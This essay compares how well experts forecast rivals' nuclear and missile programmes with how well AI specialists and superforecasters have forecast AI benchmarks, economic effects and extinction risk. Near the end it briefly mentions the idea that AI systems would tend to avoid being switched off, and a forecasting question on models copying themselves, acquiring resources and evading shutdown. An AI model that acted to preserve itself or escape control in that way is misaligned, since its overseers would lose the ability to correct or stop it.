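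New evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once, which is why McCone's request for more flights was better advice than his theory about the air defences. The agencies' best Soviet specialists spent weeks in September reasoning about whether Khrushchev would send missiles, and reached the wrong answer. Interpreters settled the question when they identified missiles in the photographs taken on 14 October.

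## What the archives show about scientists judging a rival's weapons

Physics is the same in every country, which should give scientists an advantage over country specialists. Someone who has built a bomb in New Mexico knows a good deal about how anybody would have to build one in the Urals. She can't infer from this how many workers another government will assign to the project, or whether it wants a bomb at all. If technical expertise works this way, scientists should judge what a rival could build better than they judge its effort and intentions. Four cases between 1939 and 2003 are documented well enough to test this.

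### The German bomb

The refugee physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. Otto Hahn had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, with Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann, and many of the refugees knew the German physicists personally. Rudolf Peierls and Edward Teller had both studied under Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of those who stayed. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled.

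The fear was reasonable in 1939, when the German army set its physicists to work on uranium. But Klaus Gottstein, a physicist in Munich, writes that by 1941 Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle but beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' means too. In June 1942 the physicists told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that they would need at least three to five years with the resources they had. Germany gave up on building a bomb and kept a small reactor project. The Allied physicists had no way of knowing about this decision and went on fearing a German lead for more than two years.

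An American intelligence mission called Alsos settled the question. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, was a Dutch-born physicist who had known Heisenberg for years. In Strasbourg in November 1944, he read papers that Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left behind, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The following April, in a cave at Haigerloch, the mission found the Germans' last experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

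The Allied physicists understood fission correctly but overestimated how much the German state would spend on it. Knowing Heisenberg may have made this error worse, because his brilliance as a physicist did not show how much funding he had.

German physicists made a similar mistake about the Americans. In the second half of 1945 the British held Heisenberg, Hahn and eight others at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. German History in Documents and Images has published part of the record as *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. When the physicists heard about Hiroshima at dinner on 6 August, Heisenberg said, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." Weizsäcker doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium, and Hahn had not expected such a weapon for another twenty years. They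 had believed themselves far ahead of the Allies, according to *Bomb Apologetics*, a Physics Today article about that evening. About a year earlier, a contact at the German foreign ministry had told Heisenberg of an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden and asked whether this was possible. He had answered no, "with complete conviction".

Within minutes of the nine o'clock news convincing them that the bomb was real, the German scientists suggested how the Americans might have made it. Paul Harteck thought of separating the uranium with enormous numbers of mass spectrographs, and Karl Wirtz mentioned diffusion. The Americans had used both methods. But the scale of the American project astonished the Germans. Heisenberg remarked that 180,000 people had worked on it, and Harteck replied that this was a hundred times more than Germany had. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942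 they would not have had "the moral courage" to ask their government for 120,000 men.

Their understanding of the physics also had gaps. That same night Heisenberg told Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, more than ten times what the Hiroshima bomb contained. Within about a week he had worked out a much better figure. Historians disagree over whether he had believed the larger number during the war. If he had, some of the German pessimism came from a mistake in physics, and scale alone does not explain it.

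The prisoners also argued about why they had failed. Weizsäcker said that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn did not believe him. *Bomb Apologetics* calls this a self-serving story, and Weizsäcker undermined it later that evening by saying they had all been convinced that nobody could finish a bomb during the war. The men did not know about the microphones, so he was probably not performing for the British, but he may well have been persuading himself. Other explanations fit the record of 1942 better. Kurt Diebner said that officials had wanted immediate results, and Erich Bagge said that if the state had spent ten billion marks and got nothing, every physicist would have lost his head.

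Each side assumed that the other would do what seemed sensible at home. The Allied physicists thought a bomb was worth almost any effort, so they expected a German one. The German physicists could not imagine their own government paying for a bomb and did not expect the American government to pay for one either. The belief that Germany came close to building a bomb has nevertheless lasted. Steury (2005), a CIA historian, writes in passing in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that Heisenberg was on the verge of building one when the Americans captured him, but the Farm Hall recordings contradict this.

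### The first Soviet bomb

The Americans then had to estimate how long their monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. When a government committee discussed this in May 1945, General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, thought twenty years more likely. He had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and he was trying to bring most of the world's good uranium ore under American and British control. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

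Scientists also wrote the official estimates of the next few years, and those were much worse than Bush and Conant's. According to Steury, the CIA analysts who followed the Soviet project were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. He observes that their forecasts became more precise and less accurate as they worked on the question. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they called a bomb before 1953 doubtful. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

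The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress afterwards that he did not think the agency had been taken by surprise, because the error was only a "few months". The National Security Archive notes that not everyone in Congress accepted this. He was measuring from the forecast's earliest possible date, and the Soviets beat that by about ten months. Measured from the date his analysts thought most probable, the error was nearly four years. Because the forecast gave two dates, he could choose which one to defend, and neither had a numerical probability attached.

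The analysts wrongly inferred from evidence about uranium that the Soviet programme had to be slow. The United States had access to ore that was more than 50% uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with only 1 or 2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that Soviet reserves were small, and Western export controls covered the equipment for processing the ore.

They had good evidence that it was not. From December 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Shipping papers showed some of it going to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a German team was producing uranium for the Soviets. The CIA tested samples and confirmed that they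 were suitable for making uranium metal. The monthly shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of it.

In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium indicated two large plutonium reactors, but that the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They trusted the reserve estimate. They calculated that if the Soviets now moved as fast as the Americans had, the "absolute lower limit" for a first bomb was January 1950. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals, but the analysts had no direct evidence of them.

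Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist in those years, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that people trained in science were not used to the softer information from secret informants. But the calcium evidence was also chemistry, with weights, samples and railway documents, and it was arguably firmer than the geological evidence.

The analysts may simply have trusted the kind of figure they had used in their own project, where ore supply had been a constraint.

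They made other inferences from the American experience. According to an assessment held by the National Security Archive, the Soviets had a large programme to produce heavy water, and reactors using only heavy water could not yield enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The assessment reported "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite, but did not rule graphite out. The Soviets made the plutonium for their first bomb in a graphite reactor.

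The analysts also gave no weight to espionage, which had given the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. And the Soviets knew that a bomb would work, which nobody had known in 1942. Heisenberg saw the importance of this within hours of Hiroshima. He told Hahn that Stalin had good men, such as the physicist Lev Landau, and that there was "not much to it if you know the fission".

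### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. A 2026 Foreign Policy article, which Minval republished in Russian, compares this episode with the AI race. It reports that in 1957 the US Air Force forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, based on what Soviet factories could produce. Multiplying factory capacity by time gives the most missiles a rival could have, which predicts the actual number only if the rival wants as many as it can make.

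In their joint estimate of August 1960, published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the intelligence agencies acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of the rate of missile production and could not positively identify any operational launching site apart from the test range. They tried to work out how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases, but the answer changed too much with the assumptions. So they outlined three possible Soviet missile programmes, and each agency picked the one it believed.

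The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the forecasts for mid-1961 that went with these choices. The table's later figures come from a new joint estimate of September 1961, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
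| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

American reconnaissance satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, explain much of the change. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, and they had found only a few sites. At the low end of the agencies' new range of estimates, the Soviets could fire no more than a token salvo.

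The Army's intelligence chief had come closest to the right argument a year earlier, when he objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Finding nothing is fairly strong evidence against a large force, even when the search is poor. Suppose a large Soviet force would occupy ten sites, and American intelligence had an independent 20% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding none would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

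All the agencies had access to broadly the same intelligence, and the Air Force had at least as much technical expertise in missiles as the others. Its dissent rested on its intelligence chief's belief that Soviet leaders would not be content with deterrence and would seek enough superiority to force their will on the United States. The Air Force also stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, since it operated the American bombers and ICBMs and competed with the Army and Navy for money. Self-interest and sincere belief explain the order of the estimates equally well, and which explanation is right cannot be determined from these documents.

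The September estimate concluded that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to build only a few and hurry on with a better one. No calculation of factory output would have revealed that decision, and Soviet propaganda encouraged the belief that the ICBM force was large. The Soviets were deploying many missiles, but mostly shorter-range ones aimed at Europe. The agencies estimated that there were 250 to 300 launchers for these, about as many as they had estimated before, and admitted that Soviet planners wanted more of these missiles than the agencies had supposed.

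The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) called it a myth that Americans always exaggerated Soviet forces. He argued that the United States went on to underestimate future Soviet missile and bomber deployments for a period that "dwarfs" the roughly three years of the missile gap. In 1965, for example, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said publicly that the Soviets had given up trying to match American numbers, but by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States.

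Wohlstetter was attacking the theory that overestimates drive an arms race, and people still dispute what he thought the United States should do. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* says he warned that the country was falling behind, and a reply in the association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) denies that he called for more spending. Neither argument affects his point that the forecasts erred in both directions.

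The estimates soon changed direction again. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that in the 1970s the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do. Some intelligence projections had the Soviet Union deploying as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. By the 1970s, satellites, test data and twenty years of experience had made it much easier for American analysts to count the missiles already in place, but a ten-year forecast still depended on decisions that Soviet leaders had not yet made.

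### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, but centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found that the specialists were right.

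The Energy Department's analysts relied mostly on engineering. Tests at the Oak Ridge laboratory showed that the tubes could enrich uranium, but so poorly that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year. Iraq's own prototype from before the 1991 Gulf War had been four or five times as effective. The CIA took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how much Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer had earlier quoted the Energy Department $19.27. The CIA also thought the specifications were too exact for a rocket. The Energy Department replied that inexperienced engineers often demand needless precision when they copy someone else's design.

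After the war, investigators in Iraq similarly found that some engineers had tightened the rockets' specifications to look effective, or because they feared a demanding superior and had no time to find out why the rockets were inaccurate. American analysts had treated the tighter specifications as a clue to a secret plan, the kind of error Jervis described.

A second group of technical experts got the tubes badly wrong. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. At least fourteen countries had used the same alloy in rockets. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it did too, and the new tubes matched the ones it had declared exactly, including in wall thickness. The center's two main rocket analysts said they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy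 Department had published them in August 2001. The center's judgment made the CIA more confident that the tubes were not for rockets. A CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

The Senate Intelligence Committee also concluded in 2004 that the information available before the war pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* calls the Energy Department "the only consistent bright spot" and says the department's analysts were effectively shut out.

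The department deserves only qualified praise, because in October 2002 it still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which Iraq had ended in 1991. Instead of the tubes, it relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The department conceded that the magnets had other uses, and the main reports about African uranium turned out to be based on forged documents.

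The department's analyst at the meetings told the commission that nobody had pressed Energy to agree, but that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding. Another former official said its position had "made sense politically but not substantively". Energy's caution about standing alone therefore probably explains part of the error. The agencies were also determined not to underestimate Iraq again, because inspectors had discovered in 1991 that its programme was far larger than anyone had estimated. They started from a high probability, like the specialist in the worked example, and some analysts then treated even Iraq's true explanation of the tubes as a cover story.

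The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to the truth about Iraq's nuclear programme. It had no centrifuge laboratory, so it accepted the Energy Department's judgement of the aluminium tubes. From the remaining evidence, it concluded that Iraq was making at most a limited effort to rebuild the programme, which was still an overestimate.

### Where the pattern fails

The German bomb, the missile gap and the Energy Department's half-success in 2002 mostly fit the idea that technical knowledge helps more in judging what is possible than in judging effort and intent. The Soviet bomb fits badly. Analysts had excellent evidence of effort, because a factory was sending trainloads of calcium to a uranium plant, but they discounted it because they were wrong about a physical quantity, the amount of usable uranium in Soviet ground.

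The Army's rocket analysts don't fit either, since they failed on a technical question in their own field. They presumably knew rockets well in general, but they lacked a few measurements of one Iraqi rocket, just as the CIA's physicists lacked a reliable survey of the Urals. Knowing how a class of weapons works seems to have helped only when the experts also had the facts about the rival's version. In both cases, their expertise made them slower to notice that they lacked those facts.

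The proliferation specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study did well, which suggests that people who study weapons can sometimes judge intentions too. The Manhattan Project veterans at the CIA had narrower training. Most of what they knew about building a bomb came from the United States, then the only country that had built one. It had rich ore, no spies in a rival's laboratory, and no proof beforehand that a bomb would work.

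## Forecasts and surveys of AI specialists

AI specialists can check some of their forecasts much sooner than the physicists who judged the Soviet bomb could. Researchers publish AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so anyone who predicts next year's best score soon learns how accurate they were. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs take longer to check, and no one could confirm a forecast of human extinction, so most of the forecasts that have been scored are about benchmarks.

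### Predicting test scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started an early contest of this kind in August 2021. He paid forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that rewards accuracy, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems collected by his own research group, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%. However, they overestimated how quickly image recognition would become harder to fool.

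The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts closed. A day earlier, the best published score was about 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high, so one year's outcome is a noisy test of judgement. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict MATH scores in 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that models would score above 50.3% even by then.

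Steinhardt is the source of conflicting accounts of whether AI researchers or professional forecasters did worse in these years. In 2022 he wrote that the median machine-learning researcher would probably have been even further off than the forecasters. He had no recorded predictions from researchers to check this, so he relied on his own surprise at how much progress the forecasters expected, and on remarks such as one person's complaint that MATH was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

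A year later, Steinhardt reversed his view. In Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, he compared written forecasts and ranked AI specialists above superforecasters, with Hypermind's forecasters last. He guessed that the specialists had improved partly because they were now giving formal probabilities, with a small reward for being right, whereas he had previously judged them by hallway conversations. His second ranking rests on much better evidence, but it was still provisional. The specialists and superforecasters had predicted scores for 2024, so he could only compare their answers with what the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, expected in 2023.

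Steinhardt had also registered his own forecasts, and both results fell well inside the range he expected. When he checked his reasoning, he found that he had listed most of the causes of the improvement on MATH but had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data. He got the score roughly right partly because some of his mistakes offset each other.

### The 2022 tournament

The specialists he ranked had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They gave probabilities, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, and could earn money for being accurate and persuasive. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's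 *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| What AI systems achieved | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
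| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little, but the specialists came closer. This confirms Steinhardt's second ranking for the two benchmarks he had examined. It's less clear how far the specialists' lead should count in their favour. One way to weigh it is to divide the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiply the four ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

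Multiplying the four ratios would lead someone who began with no opinion about which group understood AI progress better to favour the specialists by 65 to 1. That calculation is valid only if the four outcomes were independent, and they were closer to four results of the same surprise, that language models improved very quickly. On that view, the evidence favours the specialists by little more than one of the ratios would alone, somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1.

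Some of the specialists' advantage may also have come from hearing news early. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to MATH scores above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt says they had missed Minerva, the model that had just reached 50%. A participant commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he already knew how well GPT-4 had done, months before the public did.

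Specialists in climate technology made less accurate forecasts than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made the AI specialists more accurate, because AI advanced quickly, and the climate specialists less accurate. It is possible that people who work on a technology usually expect a lot of it, and that the AI specialists were right through luck rather than insight.

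Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured these rules. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

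### Why a good record didn't settle the argument about extinction

The same people also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median specialist put it at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

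A government can't wait until 2100 to find out who was right. The most promising substitute available is to give more weight to people whose shorter forecasts have proved accurate. For anyone taking advice on AI, the most important result of the tournament is therefore that accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction or other long-term risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such risks comes slowly and that good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

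The result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging extinction. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and luck hides real relationships. If researchers measured beliefs about risk perfectly but accuracy only roughly, they would see:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores due to lasting skill)

If that share were a fifth and the true correlation were 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.13. With 169 people and no true relationship, chance produces correlations between −0.15 and 0.15 about 95% of the time, so 0.13 would be indistinguishable from chance. Most of the questions were also unrelated to AI, and someone who is excellent at judging the price of hydrogen may have no idea what a powerful AI system would do. More questions resolve in 2030 and will give a better test, but until then a superforecaster's record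 is not a good reason to prefer her estimate of 1% to a specialist's 6%.

The specialists' higher estimate also has problems. According to figures quoted in the discussion under the announcement, 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists who signed up dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that some answers reflected a general sense of how fragile the world is, and not only knowledge of AI.

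### From test scores to effects

A more recent exercise asked about effects as well as scores. The AI Digest, an online publication, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom said they had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
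|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

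Apart from the hacking test, the forecasters did quite well on the benchmarks, where they could extrapolate from earlier scores. They did worse on AI's effects, expecting far too little revenue and far too much public worry. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

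The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training in biology. OpenAI sets this rating itself, so the forecasters had to predict the company's decision as well as its models' abilities. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. As in the tournament, a year of results did little to show which long-range view was better.

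Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known mistake in forecasting AI's effects. Few people understood the technology better, and his work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize in Physics. In Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Software did become good at finding many things in scans, and American regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology.

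Hospitals still kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016, and that they used AI in their work. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Even with a perfect forecast of the software, Hinton would not have known how many radiologists hospitals would need. If reading scans takes 40% of a radiologist's time and software takes over all of it, she can handle 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as many patients. If quicker results then lead doctors to order twice as many scans, hospitals need 2/1.67, or 1.2, times as many radiologists as before. To predict that number, Hinton would have had to know how radiologists spend their time and how many more scans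 doctors would order, and to guess who would be liable when a machine missed a tumour.

One famous mistake doesn't show that AI specialists usually exaggerate AI's effects, and the revenue forecasts for 2025 were too low. But much of the uncertainty does seem to be about effects. Karger and Kuusela (2026) traced experts' disagreement about AI's economic impact mainly to different beliefs about what highly capable AI will do, and less to different beliefs about how soon it will arrive. If they are right, better forecasts of benchmark scores would not resolve most of that disagreement.

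### Asking researchers about danger

Katja Grace led the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The results of the latest survey, from December 2024, came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), her team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues. The team received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people invited by mistake.

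The surveys asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which researchers gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. In the latest survey, their estimate for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see what machines would still have to learn in the 56 years after they could do every task. Grace's team don't know why the gap is so large. It was even wider in the 2023 survey, at 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations (Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

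Respondents gave very different answers to two nearly equivalent questions, so many probably had no date in mind before being asked. The trend between surveys is more informative than any single date, because the wording stayed much the same and researchers moved their estimates closer to the present as models improved. But the later estimates also imply that the earlier ones were wrong, and the latest may be wrong too.

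The researchers gave an average chance of 18.3%, and a median of 10%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These estimates should include outcomes in which humanity survives under the permanent control of machines, although people often quote them as the chance of extinction alone. The average is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. About 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

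In 2023 the median answer to this question was 5% and the average was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The average barely moved over the next year, even though the median doubled to 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. In the latest survey 51% of respondents said 10% or more, so if two in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%.

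The low response rate is a more serious worry. The 51% is about 760 of the 1,489 people whose answers to the danger questions Grace's team combined, or just under 4% of everyone invited. Nearly everybody who ignored the email may have thought the risk negligible, though this is unlikely. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. That makes bias by age or seniority, for example, less likely, but worried people in each group may still have been keener to answer. The bias could also run the other way, because the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues Grace's team drew on.

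Samples of volunteers can differ widely. People who chose to attend a public evening event on AI risk at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey before it began, and their average estimate was 50.5%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Several gave high estimates, but Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

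The numbers these employees give often can't be compared. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, and 70% over three years would be about 33% a year. Williams's figure is seven times Hubinger's as stated, but about thirty times as high per year. His overall estimate could be much lower if he thinks regulation is likely. Newspapers can also blur these details. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported Hubinger's ten-year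 period correctly, but the summary above the article said "this decade", which has only a few years left.

The definition of a disaster matters as much as the period. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in three rounds. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance each of causing one within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks overlap, so the combined chance could be a good deal lower.

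The format in which people state a probability can change their estimate. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people who had to state the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who had to use percentages. An institute employee replied that specialists were probably less affected, since most had already thought about the subject. That is a reasonable guess, but even a much smaller effect would matter when the dispute is over whether the risk is 1% or 6%.

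The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly questions a standing panel of specialists and superforecasters. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November 2025. The researchers, though experienced, initially misdescribed one result. They had asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had most closely matched a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the report presented as the probability of that scenario. But a panellist could be certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" and that most would choose something slower, in which case 23% would not be her probability for the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

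A later wave, published in February 2026, provoked another argument about wording. The institute wrote in its summary that AI systems were expected to overtake the best human forecasters within a few years, and mentioned only in a clause that people disputed how much this would mean. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report is very different from the summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

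### When equally qualified people disagree

Perhaps specialists disagree about danger because some of them haven't heard the arguments. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is one of the main reasons people give for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas.

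An engineer can build excellent models without needing this concept. The finding doesn't show that learning it makes people worry, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers than people who think the fear is silly.

A follow-up to the 2022 tournament tested what happens when both sides do learn the arguments. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described it to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they largely understood each other by the end, but their estimates hardly changed. Ignorance of the arguments therefore doesn't explain their disagreement,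 though it may still explain some of the disagreement in Field's much broader sample.

Nor were the two sides waiting for different news. The institute asked them how the answers to various questions by 2030 would change their minds. Even the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap of 25. One question was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that if it happened, their estimate of the danger would rise from 0.1% to 1%. For those answers to be consistent, their estimate would have to fall to about 0.09% if it did not happen:

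0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%

They almost certainly expected to finish where they started. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants in the main tournament also agreed more about AI's near future than about its risks.

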